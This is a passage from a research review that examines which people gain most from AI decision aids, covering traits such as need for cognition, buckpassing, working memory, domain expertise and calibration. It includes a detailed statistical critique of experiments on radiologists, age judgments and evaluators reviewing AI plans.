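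This was again an association between trait and performance. People high in need for cognition were also more confident, and people who scored higher on one of the curiosity measures asked for the AI's help less often. Participants who requested help were less confident. Cau and Spano take this as a sign that seeking advice may undermine self-confidence, but it could equally be that unsure people ask for help.

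### Avoiding decisions and reading carefully

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, used a questionnaire to measure how people cope with the stress of decisions. One scale measures "buckpassing", a tendency to avoid decisions or leave them to others. Another measures vigilance, a tendency to search thoroughly for information before deciding. A third measures hypervigilance, a tendency to make hurried and anxious decisions.

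The 810 participants were volunteers from 69 countries who wanted to learn about their decision-making style. Each judged whether ten statements about nutrition were facts or myths. They could answer straight away, or click to see ChatGPT's verdict and then again for its explanation. The verdict was wrong for four statements, and participants knew that the AI might make mistakes.

People with high buckpassing scores looked at the AI's verdict on 33% of statements, compared with 25% for people with low scores. They also reported relying on it more. The link between buckpassing and looking at verdicts weakened slightly once the researchers allowed for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinions of AI (p = 0.06). When people opened an explanation, they took about 14 seconds on average to answer. Each additional point on the 12-point buckpassing scale was associated with answering 0.4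 seconds faster, and each additional point of vigilance with answering 0.5 seconds slower. For a typical difference between people, either effect amounts to little more than a second. Hypervigilance had no significant effect on any of these measures.

Mei and colleagues conclude that buckpassers are more susceptible to misinformation from AI, but their data do not establish this. Accuracy averaged 70% and did not differ significantly between decision-making styles. However, the experiment could hardly have revealed a difference, because high scorers on buckpassing looked at the AI's verdict on less than one more statement in ten than low scorers did. Even if they had accepted every extra verdict, and so been right on 60% of those statements instead of 70%, their overall accuracy would have fallen by less than 1 percentage point. The effect could be larger or absent in a job where people must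 consult the AI on every item.

All these results are associations. Every participant could use the AI, so the researchers could not calculate anyone's gain from it. Participants also chose when to consult it, and probably did so when they were unsure. The study is most useful for learning who will consult an optional aid, which experiments with compulsory advice cannot show. This matters because an aid designed for careful readers will do little for someone who opens it to avoid deciding.

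### Questioning an AI system's plan

The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues comes closer to the work of checking a modern AI system. Its 214 participants reviewed long texts by GPT-4o and the plans the model had followed. The five tasks included summarising a news article, analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted flaws in three of the plans, and these carried over into the drafts. One plan had an incorrect step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant steps. Participants wrote feedback, which the researchers scored as accurate if it identified the flaw or correctly found none.

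Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and those who considered what might go wrong gave the least accurate, a significant difference. But no prompt was significantly better than the control condition in the simple comparisons of accuracy or overreliance, so the experiment gives only weak support to cognitive forcing.

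The team measured need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking, a disposition to look for evidence against one's own views and take it seriously. They then tested whether either trait, or people's experience with AI, changed the effect of the prompts on accuracy. Adding these interactions did not significantly improve the statistical model (p = 0.27). Few studies of this kind of aid have tested for such interactions directly, but this one had four groups of only 45 to 60 people and could have missed a moderate effect.

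Strangely, more open-minded participants seemed to be worse at the task in the same model. Each additional point on the six-point scale of open-minded thinking multiplied the odds of accurate feedback by 0.72 (p < 0.001). Higher need for cognition was associated with more accurate feedback, but not significantly (p = 0.07).

Both associations may have the wrong sign. The model puts accuracy at 33% for people who looked for assumptions, 42% for those with both prompts, 52% for the control group and 58% for those who considered what might go wrong. In the raw data, this order is exactly reversed. People also did worse on flawed plans in the raw data but better on them in the model. The simplest explanation is that the model was predicting inaccurate rather than accurate feedback. In that case, open-minded people were more accurate, and people high in need for cognition were, if anything, less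 accurate. The test of interaction would not change, since swapping right and wrong answers does not affect how well such a model fits. Until someone checks the coding, the reported association is not a reason to avoid open-minded evaluators.

Participants also rated how ready the AI's work was to use, before and after the prompts. The more open-minded participants changed their rating less often, which is surprising because they say they welcome evidence against their views. They may have thought harder before giving the first rating. Participants who changed their rating were not clearly more accurate.

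### Working memory and automated systems

Research on working memory comes mainly from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and often concerns operators who supervise automated systems.

*Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Performance and Trust with Various Degrees of Automation* (Ericka Rovira, Richard Pak and Anne McLaughlin, 2017) varied how much of the task the automation did, from gathering or organising information at a low degree to recommending what to do at a high degree. Higher degrees of automation improved performance when the automation was correct and worsened it when the automation was wrong. This harm was greatest for people with lower working memory, who also trusted the automation more.

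The result fits the simple model of knowing and deferring if people with lower working memory defer more because they can't easily work out their own answer while considering a recommendation. A low-degree aid leaves the last step to the user, so its mistakes do less damage.

Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2017) found a different pattern among older adults. Those with higher working memory did better when the automation was correct, but everyone did poorly when it was wrong. Working memory did not change the effect of the degree of automation. Good working memory therefore doesn't reliably protect people from bad automated advice. It may help only those who have enough of it to form their own judgment in the time available.

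Supervising automation also requires people to keep watching for rare failures. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues (2021) had 73 people monitor automated searches that failed only twice in about 40 minutes. About a third noticed when the system missed a target, and about two thirds noticed when it raised a false alarm. The people who caught the false alarm scanned the display differently around the time it happened. This difference in behaviour during the task does not show that a trait measured beforehand would have predicted who monitored better.

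Pak, McLaughlin and the psychologist Randall Engle have since argued that human factors researchers should measure attention control instead of working memory. Attention control is the ability to keep one's attention on a goal and resist distraction. The usual span tasks require both storage and control of attention, so researchers can't tell from a high score which of the two helped. The distinction matters for choosing an aid, because notes or a summary can help someone who forgets what a document said but not someone whose attention drifts after 50 correct answers in a row.

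Monitoring automation resembles judging an AI's argument in some ways. In both tasks, people have to form their own view while a machine offers one, and a long run of correct output can make them careless. An evaluator who approves or rejects a stream of bare predictions under time pressure does nearly the same job as the operator of an automated system.

Reading a critique or a debate is less like monitoring an automated display. A monitor mainly has to look at the right place at the right time, and anyone who does will usually see the target, whereas an evaluator can study a flawed argument for ten minutes and still miss the flaw. But the evaluator can reread a written argument and take notes, which should make working memory matter less, at least when there is no deadline. It might matter more in a long debate, where a judge has to compare a claim with something the other side said several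 pages earlier. Debaters also try to persuade the judge, unlike automated displays. The findings on working memory are therefore a reasonable guide to who will struggle with quick recommendations, but a poor guide to who will be misled by a persuasive argument.

The table below gives the kind of test behind each result.

| Study | Trait | Aid | Sample | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Need for cognition | Cognitive forcing or ordinary explanations | 199 people | Separate test in each half | Some gains significant only in the upper half; difference between halves not tested |
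| *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* | Need for cognition | Loan predictions, with or without explanations | 288 people | Association | No significant difference in accuracy or difficulty |
| Cau and Spano, explanation scope | Need for cognition | Local or model-centric explanations | 133 decisions | Interaction | Crossover in overreliance (p = 0.041) |
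| Cau and Spano, on-demand explanations | Need for cognition and curiosity | Four kinds of explanation on request | At least 96 people | Association | No significant difference in accuracy or overreliance |
| Mei and colleagues | Buckpassing and vigilance | Optional ChatGPT verdicts and explanations | 810 people | Association | Buckpassers consulted the AI more and read less; vigilant people read longer; accuracy similar |
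| Ghosh and colleagues | Open-minded thinking and need for cognition | Prompts to question an AI's plan | 214 people | Interaction and association | No significant interaction; open-minded people reportedly less accurate, but the sign is doubtful |
| Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin | Working memory | Low or high degrees of automation | Adults | Interaction | Wrong automation did most harm at low working memory |
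| Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues | Working memory | Low or high degrees of automation | Older adults | Interaction | Working memory helped only when the automation was correct |

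## Experiments comparing experts with novices

People bring much the same working memory and thinking style to every task, but their domain knowledge helps with only some tasks. Researchers can therefore vary domain knowledge either by recruiting people who differ in it, such as radiologists and emergency physicians, or by giving the same people one task they know well and another they don't.

Experiments that recruit professionals test the people an organisation might employ, but these experts differ from novices in age, motivation and confidence as well as expertise. Testing the same people on familiar and unfamiliar material removes most of those differences, although people are usually more confident about familiar material. However, one set of material may be harder than the other, or the AI may make different kinds of mistakes on it.

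Most experiments of either kind lack an unaided condition, so they can show who judges better with an aid but not who gains more from it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) showed each of 96 native English speakers how an AI classifier had read handwritten digits, half of them ordinary numerals and half in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Participants first saw a standard version of each digit with its value. They then saw each of the classifier's readings with three similar images from its training data as an explanation. In each script, 12 readings were right and 9 were wrong.

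Participants recognised nearly all the correct readings of familiar digits and 90% of those of Kannada digits. They spotted 77% of the errors in familiar digits but only 43% in Kannada. They spent about 15 seconds on an error in either script, so haste doesn't seem to explain the difference. A standard version shows what a digit should look like, but not how much handwriting can vary from it before the digit becomes a different one.

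Novices' false alarms can be as much of a problem as the errors they miss. The classifier was right about 96% of the time, but the researchers had collected extra errors for the experiment. If people kept the same rates over 1,000 ordinary readings, 40 of them wrong, they would catch 31 errors and reject about 3 correct readings with familiar digits. With Kannada digits, they would catch 17 errors and reject about 95 correct readings. They might do even worse, because people tend to pay less attention when errors are rare.

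Ford and Keane conclude that explanations did not help people spot errors in Kannada, but the experiment cannot establish this because every participant saw explanations. In an earlier experiment they describe, which used only familiar digits, explanations made errors seem less wrong, though people still recognised them as errors. Repeating that experiment with Kannada digits would show whether explanations mislead novices more. Novices' opinions may be a poor guide to whether explanations help them. Participants rated explanations of errors 3.7 out of 5 for helpfulness in Kannada and 3.5 in the familiar script, even though they caught far fewer of the Kannada errors.

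### Predicting crime and tree cover

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) included groups that received no explanations. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In another, 561 people predicted whether the main type of tree in an area was spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about tree cover.

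Each participant made 32 predictions, answering alone, then seeing a model's prediction, then giving a final answer. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw one of four kinds:

- **Feature importance:** how heavily the model weighs each fact in general.
- **Feature contribution:** how far each fact pushed this particular prediction.
- **Nearest neighbours:** similar cases from the past.
- **Counterfactuals:** what would have to change for the model to predict something else.

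Wang and Yin judged explanations by whether they helped people understand the model, notice when it was unsure, and trust it to the right degree. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that many of the explanations achieved none of these aims on the less familiar task. On the more familiar task, feature contributions achieved more of them than the other kinds of explanation did, while counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model appropriately. The extended version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that feature contributions also worked best on the familiar task with a more complex model.

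This looks like capitalisation, since explanations helped more when people knew the subject. But each level of knowledge had only one task, and predicting crime differs from predicting tree cover in many other ways. Knowledge was also self-rated. Most people have views about crime, which may make them feel knowledgeable without making them good at predicting it. The tree experiment was also smaller, with about 112 people per condition compared with 156 in the crime experiment, so it was somewhat more likely to miss a real effect.

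### Physicians with right and wrong advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. The internal and emergency physicians often read such X-rays but had less training in doing so. Every case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system. Attributing the advice to AI did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy.

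The published figures imply the accuracies in the first two rows below:

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 90% | 75% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 50% | 38% |
| Physicians who got both wrong-advice cases wrong | 28% | 42% |
| Physicians who got both wrong-advice cases right | 28% | 17% |

Radiologists were more accurate than the other physicians with both right and wrong advice. But radiologists' accuracy was 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians' was 38 points lower. Expertise therefore made physicians more accurate but no less dependent on the quality of the advice. Radiologists were better at noticing wrong advice, rating it 1 point lower than right advice on a seven-point scale, while the others rated it 0.4 points lower. Radiologists still misdiagnosed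 half of the patients for whom they had wrong advice.

Nobody worked without advice, so the 40-point difference could come mostly from right advice helping or mostly from wrong advice harming. If the radiologists would have scored 85% unaided and the others 55%, right advice would have helped the others more (20 points against 5) and wrong advice would have harmed the radiologists more (35 points against 17). Other unaided scores would give a different pattern.

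Gaube and colleagues emphasise how much individuals varied: some physicians resisted all the wrong advice and others resisted none. But each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so chance would produce much of this variation. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would resist both times and 25% neither time, close to the actual 28% for each. This may be why none of the personal characteristics the team measured predicted who would be misled.

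A second experiment tested the effect of explaining advice, but all the advice was correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 106 radiologists and 117 other physicians reviewed X-rays with or without arrows pointing to the area on which the suggested diagnosis was based. Accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher with arrows among the other physicians (p = 0.042) and 3.4 points higher among radiologists (p = 0.12).

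The statistical model did not test for the interaction that the title suggests. The p-values imply that the two effects differed by 2.3 points with a standard error of about 3.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Radiologists also had less room to improve, and arrows did seem to help them on the hardest case.

The way the team scored accuracy is a bigger problem. Because the advice was always right, the team counted a diagnosis as correct whenever the physician agreed with it. A physician who approved everything without looking at an X-ray would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped physicians see the disease or just made the advice more persuasive.

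In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025) compared 11 physicians with 10 medical students on forearm fractures in children, using advice that was sometimes wrong. One system recommended and defended a single diagnosis and treatment, while another let users test several possibilities. They suggest that the second system made only the novices less accurate when the advice was wrong. However, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.21), and detecting an effect of that size with 80% power would take about 100 people. The paper is also inconsistent about which system a positive score favours. A systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, which de Vries and colleagues cite, provides stronger support for a difference. It found that both experts and novices rely too much on automated advice, but novices more so.

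### Whether the user can check the answer

Verifiability could explain when expertise matters. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. Many explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer. An AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one.

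Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI system's answer is that the maze can be solved, the user could confirm this unaided only by solving it. If the system also draws a path, the user can trace it with a finger and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the answer but can't refute it, because another path may exist even if the one drawn crosses a wall. A path is also less useful for some questions. If the user wants to know which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them isn't enough to tell. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help.

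Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, they judge that the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 others, the explanation did not allow verification, and the combination did not beat both. In the remaining three, the combination did beat both, but a recommendation with a confidence score and no explanation was enough to achieve this. All 29 results fit the theory, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations.

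Verification also requires some knowledge. Anyone can check a path through a maze, but an arrow pointing to a shadow on an X-ray is little use to someone who doesn't know what a healthy lung looks like. Fok and Weld draw on older research on groups, which found that people who can't solve a problem may still know enough to recognise the solution when a colleague proposes it. An evaluator needs enough knowledge to recognise a correct answer, which is less than they would need to produce one.

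A further example from Fok and Weld shows who should gain. Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, on a task with 1,000 possible answers. An AI system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both people recognise every correct answer. They accept those and otherwise rely on themselves, which raises Avery to 82% and Blake to 55%. More generally, let p be an evaluator's unaided accuracy, a the AI's accuracy, and v the share of the AI's correct answers that the evaluator can recognise. If the evaluator never accepts a wrong answer, then:

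gain = v × a × (1 − p)

When everyone can verify equally well, the aid compensates for a lack of expertise. Avery would gain more than Blake only if Avery recognised correct answers more than 2.5 times as often. Experts should therefore gain most from explanations that take expertise to check, and novices from those that anyone can check.

The evidence that expertise lets people verify a model's answers is suggestive at best. The digits experiment supports this idea, since people given the same kind of explanation were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones in a script they knew. But they might have been just as good without the explanation. The results on reoffending fit the idea less well. Fok and Weld class those explanations as impossible to verify, because nobody can confirm a prediction about the future by reading an explanation of it, yet some explanations still helped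 with the more familiar task.

Knowing a subject may help people even when they can't prove an AI's answer wrong, because they might notice that a reason given for it is odd. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that people weigh an AI's output against their own intuition, which can come from domain knowledge, experience or pattern recognition.

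Giving people domain knowledge directly would be a better test of its effect than comparing people who already have it with people who don't. Dikmen and Burns (2022), whose experiment Ford and Keane describe, gave non-experts an investment assistant that was sometimes wrong. The researchers also told some participants why each factor mattered. Those participants trusted the assistant less and made fewer risky investments, sometimes against its advice. This suggests that a little domain knowledge can make novices more willing to overrule an AI system, at least when the knowledge bears directly on the decision.

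### Comparing people's ability with the AI's

An evaluator's expertise may matter less than whether they outperform the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

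The second result depended heavily on who was better. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They give an example from Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who used the same design, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

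| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the AI's help, people gained 14 points on the hotel reviews and 9 on the birds. Compared with simply accepting the AI's answers, however, they scored 4 points lower on the reviews and 17 points higher on the birds. In the simple model of knowing and deferring, the novice likewise gains more from the AI, but the expert improves more on the AI's answers.

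These results describe groups of people on particular tasks, so they don't show how individuals differ. In the hotel experiment, the participants who were best at spotting fakes could have gained the most or the least without changing the 69% average. Experiments in which people beat the AI also differ from the others in subject, type of AI and much else. To find out whether better evaluators gain more, researchers have to compare individuals who do the same task with the same AI.

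The same caution applies to factors that made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, including explanations and participant type. Experiments with doctors usually involve different tasks from experiments with online workers, which could hide an effect of expertise. If explanations help experts and harm novices, the two effects could also cancel out in the average. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that some of their factors interacted but had too few experiments to check.

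The same team's *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, had reached 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone.

Two of its findings differ from those of 2024. Online workers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). If online workers know less about the tasks, this is the opposite of compensation, but they may instead be less motivated. Explanations were also associated with larger gains (p = 0.002). They may not have helped people verify answers, because an explanation that merely persuades people to defer to the AI also raises their accuracy whenever the AI is better than they are. The team tested many factors without correcting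 for the number of tests, and describes the comparisons as exploratory.

### When AI systems overtake experts

As AI systems improve, more experts are in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. This shift is probably furthest along in tasks like oversight. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI clearly outperformed people on tasks that involved choosing between options, but the two were more alike on creative tasks.

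Overruling an AI system improves on its answers only if the errors an evaluator corrects outnumber the right answers the evaluator spoils. Let c be the share of the AI's errors that the evaluator corrects and f the share of its right answers that the evaluator wrongly replaces. The evaluator improves on an AI of accuracy a only if:

c(1 − a) > f × a, or equivalently a < c/(c + f)

In the digits experiment, c was 77% for familiar digits and 43% for Kannada digits, assuming that people who spotted an error could also supply the right digit. Their false alarm rates were about 0.35% and 10%, respectively. Their corrections would therefore improve a classifier of familiar digits until it was about 99.5% accurate, but a classifier of Kannada digits only until it was about 81% accurate. Novices' corrections thus start to do more harm than good at a much lower AI accuracy than experts' corrections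 do. The experts' limit may fall as AI improves, because the remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot.

Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may still be worth including if they reduce rare but very damaging errors, even when the AI is more accurate overall. In that case, an evaluator could flag doubtful answers for closer review instead of replacing them.

An expert who is worse than the AI at finding answers may still be able to check them. A person who takes an hour to solve a maze can follow a drawn path in seconds. The value of an expert's knowledge then depends on whether the AI can present its answer in a form the expert can verify. Gaube and colleagues tried this with arrows on X-rays, but they tested the arrows only on correct diagnoses, so we don't know from their study whether arrows would help a radiologist reject a wrong one.

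## Studies that measure the same people with and without AI

The most direct way to estimate how much a person gains from an AI aid is to measure their accuracy with and without it. This also removes the noise that differences in skill add when researchers compare separate groups. Gaube and colleagues never had their physicians work without advice, so their study can't show how much any physician gained from it.

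Nobody can judge the same case for the first time twice, so every such study involves a compromise. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used three designs to find out how 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays, half with AI and half without. They never saw a patient twice, but by chance some had easier cases in one half than in the other.
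- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays in four sessions at least two weeks apart, with AI for half of the readings. They might have remembered the AI's earlier predictions, though the researchers found no sign of this.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then read them again with it. They had no earlier predictions to remember, but some of their improvement could have come from taking a second look.

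Even with these designs, one person's gain is hard to measure precisely. If someone is right about 70% of the time and answers 80 questions with AI and 80 without, the measured gain has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is as much as a good aid might add. A ranking of individuals by measured gain would mostly reflect luck, so researchers look for traits that correlate with larger gains across many people.

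### Judging ages from photographs

Caplin and colleagues asked 732 US adults to judge whether the people in 160 photographs were over 21. Half of the photographs showed people aged 16 to 19, and half showed people aged 23 to 26. The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI model's estimates for 80 of the photographs, while the other 239 never saw any. They measured everyone's ability and calibration on the 80 photographs without AI estimates, then used the other 80 to compare participants who had AI with those who didn't.

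People without AI were right 65.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 6.9 percentage points. The AI alone did better than about 94% of unaided participants, and 68% of those who had its help would have done better by copying it every time. When working alone, 79.5% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence was 10.6 points higher than average accuracy.

Less able participants gained more from AI, by 2.2 points for each standard deviation of ability. Among people of equal ability, those with better calibration gained more, by 1.4 points per standard deviation. Both results were statistically significant. Calibration made almost no difference to how well people did alone, so it seems to help specifically with using the AI. The estimates imply the following for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait:

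| Ability | Calibration | Without AI | With AI | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 61.8% | 68.8% | 7.0 |
| Low | High | 62.2% | 71.9% | 9.7 |
| High | Low | 69.8% | 72.4% | 2.6 |
| High | High | 70.1% | 75.5% | 5.4 |

Without AI, an able but poorly calibrated judge is 7.5 points more accurate than a less able but well-calibrated one, but with AI the difference is only half a point. The most accurate judges with AI are still those who are both able and well calibrated, although they gain less from it than less able judges who are equally well calibrated.

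The results look worse when judged as oversight. In an online appendix, Caplin and colleagues separate the photographs the AI got right, about 76% of them, from those it got wrong. For a typical participant, AI raised accuracy from 70% to 84% when it was right and lowered it from 53% to 36% when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, participants rejected 36% of the AI's errors and 16% of its correct answers. By the rule for when overruling an AI improves accuracy, people with these rates would improve only an AI that was less than about 68% accurate. This AI was more accurate than that, so participants did better with it than without it but worse than the AI alone.

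The appendix also shows that, among people of equal ability, each standard deviation of extra confidence reduced the benefit of a correct AI prediction by 2.5 points. It also seemed to reduce the harm from a wrong prediction by 1.9 points, but that estimate has a standard error of 1.3 and could be due to chance. This is roughly what the model of knowing and deferring predicts, since overconfident people override both good and bad advice. The experiment included too few underconfident people to show much about the effects of underconfidence.

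Two checks suggest that the calibration result doesn't merely reflect how imprecisely 80 photographs measure ability. Imprecision could have produced the result because, of two people with the same score, the less confident one might be less able and have been lucky, and less able people gain more from AI. But then calibration should also have predicted accuracy among people who never had AI, and it didn't. Caplin and colleagues also corrected for the imprecision by repeatedly splitting the 80 photographs into random halves and using the scores from one half to adjust those from the other. The estimates grew to 4.8 points for ability and 1.8 for calibration, and both remained significant.

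Caplin and colleagues then calculated what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated. They compared the predicted accuracy of people at the 25th and 75th percentiles:

| | Gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.84 points | |
| With AI, actual calibration | 3.86 points | 34% |
| With AI, perfect calibration | 2.30 points | 61% |

The gap would shrink further with perfect calibration because less able participants also tended to be less well calibrated, which limited their gains. This projection from the regression assumes that good calibration causes larger gains and that people who acquired it would benefit as much as people who already had it. Caplin and colleagues cite evidence that training can improve calibration, sometimes in less than an hour. But they did not train anyone, so showing that such training helps people use AI would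 require another experiment.

### Radiologists' gains were hard to predict

Feiyang Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for similar patterns among 140 of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The radiologists read X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a broken rib. The correct answer was the average probability given by five experienced chest specialists. A radiologist's error was the distance from that average, and the gain was the reduction in error with AI.

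The effect of AI ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a deterioration of 1.3 over all 15 findings. For the general question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, it ranged from an improvement of 5.6 points to a deterioration of 8.9.

Yu and colleagues tried to predict these gains from years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. They fitted a model to half of the 136 radiologists who had answered a survey, used it to predict gains in the other half, and then swapped the halves. The radiologists with higher predicted gains improved by 0.07 points on average, and those with lower predicted gains improved by 0.09. Dividing the radiologists by their actual gains instead gave one group that improved by 0.47 points and another that got worse by 0.36. The three characteristics therefore did not appear to predict gains, but the averages of 0.07 and 0.09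 each had a margin of error of about 0.3, so the characteristics could still be moderately useful predictors.

Unaided skill did not significantly predict gain from AI once Yu and colleagues corrected a statistical flaw by measuring unaided error and gain on separate cases (split sampling). It had looked like a much better predictor when they measured both on the same cases. In that analysis, each extra point of unaided error went with 0.357 points of extra gain (p < 0.001). At that rate, a radiologist with an error of 14 points would be expected to gain 1.4 points more than one with an error of 10.

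The false association came from regression to the mean. Even if AI helped everyone equally, reusing cases would produce this slope between unaided error and gain:

slope = chance variation in unaided error / total variation in unaided error

If chance accounted for 30% of the differences in the radiologists' measured error, the slope would be 0.30 even with no real relationship. Yu and colleagues got a slope of 0.309 from reusing cases, before adjustment for measurement noise.

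Unaided error predicted aided error, even with split sampling. Across five groups of radiologists, ordered from lowest to highest unaided error, average error with AI was 8.0, 8.6, 10.2, 12.0 and 14.9 points. A hospital could therefore use an unaided test to find radiologists who would be accurate with AI, but not those whom AI would help most.

The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more than any characteristic of the radiologists that Yu and colleagues measured. Predictions within 20 points of the specialists' average reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points, while predictions more than 80 points away increased it by 17 points. Such large AI errors were rare, and the X-rays involved may have been unusual in other ways, but radiologists did not dismiss all of the wrong predictions.

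### Adding calibration to the analysis

Martin reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists, adding the measure of calibration from the age experiment. An answer counted as accurate if the radiologist and the specialists' average were on the same side of 50%. The figures below show the change in gain, in percentage points, for each additional standard deviation of ability (unaided accuracy) or calibration:

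| Analysis | Radiologists | Ability | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability alone | 227 | −0.339 (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration alone | 227 | | −0.009 (p = 0.960) |
| Both together | 227 | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | +0.493 (p = 0.026) |
| Both, in a subsample | 140 | −0.431 (p = 0.195) | +0.337 (p = 0.246) |
| Both, leaving out the design where AI always came second | 192 | −0.654 (p = 0.026) | +0.393 (p = 0.132) |

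Ability and calibration each predict gains better when the analysis includes both. The estimates imply a correlation of about 0.7 between them, so accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated. Their accuracy left them less to gain, but their calibration helped them gain more, and the two effects partly cancelled out. The association for ability alone should therefore be about −0.685 + 0.7 × 0.493 = −0.34, which matches the table. Calibration alone has almost no association with gains, because the cancellation is nearly complete. A hospital that tested only calibration would learn almost nothing about who benefits from AI, since calibration predicts gains only among radiologists of similar accuracy.

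The results of the two analyses conflict less than their conclusions do. Yu and colleagues report that unaided skill is a poor predictor of gains, while Martin reports that less accurate radiologists gain more. But when both test skill alone, both find that weaker radiologists gain slightly more and that the association is not significant at the 5% level. They disagree only when Martin adds calibration, which Yu and colleagues did not test as a predictor. Yu and colleagues use "calibration" to mean how close a radiologist's probabilities are to the specialists', which measures performance rather than self-knowledge.

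Their measures of gain also differ. Suppose the specialists put the chance of pneumonia at 5%. A radiologist whose estimate falls from 30% to 10% with AI has reduced the error by 20 points, but Martin's measure shows no change because both estimates are on the correct side of 50%. A radiologist whose estimate falls from 55% to 45% has reduced the error by 10 points, but goes from wrong to right on Martin's measure.

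Martin's measure is also weak because most findings are absent from most X-rays. Among the findings that Agarwal and colleagues pooled, the specialists' average was above 50% for only 4.3%, so someone who called every finding absent would have been right about 96% of the time. Martin's radiologists, working from a slightly longer list, were right about 90% of the time without AI. A cautious radiologist who raises many false alarms can therefore look less able than one who misses disease. Part of the larger gain among "less able" radiologists may come from AI reducing their false alarms, which would be an improvement but may not make them better at finding disease.

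The samples also differ, because Yu and colleagues left out 87 of the 227 radiologists. When Martin tried to limit the analysis to the remaining 140, using a list that could not be confirmed as theirs, both estimates shrank by about a third and neither was significant. The smaller sample could explain this, since the confidence intervals still include the estimates for all 227. The choice of design seems to matter more for calibration. The calibration estimate was largest, at 0.812, among the 35 radiologists who always had AI on their second reading, when the second look itself could also have helped. Without these 35, ability still predicts gains, but calibration no longer does so significantly.

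The estimates for ability and calibration each kept the same direction across all 16 versions of the joint analysis. Ability was significant in 13 versions and calibration in seven, though some versions used much smaller samples and so were more likely to miss significance. There is therefore fairly consistent evidence that less accurate radiologists gain more when calibration is held fixed. The evidence that better-calibrated radiologists gain more is weaker than in the age experiment.

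Martin's reanalysis is also not an independent check on the age experiment, because Martin discloses having co-written the paper reporting it. Martin did not preregister the reanalysis. In the first version, from June 2026, Martin used only the 68 radiologists who read the same cases both ways and called the result a replication. By November, the analysis covered all 227 radiologists, and Martin had removed "replication" from the title. A different team that fixed its methods in advance and used new radiologists could run a stronger test.

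Agarwal and colleagues cite both analyses and conclude that unaided accuracy does not reliably predict gains, whereas better calibration does. This overstates how useful calibration is. In Martin's data, calibration predicted gains only when the analysis also included accuracy, which was the stronger predictor.

### How radiologists combined AI predictions with their own judgment

Agarwal and colleagues studied why radiologists gained so little from a good AI system. They focused on two broad radiological findings, on which the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When shown the AI's predictions, radiologists moved their own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average their answers came no closer to the specialists' verdict. Access to the patient's medical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

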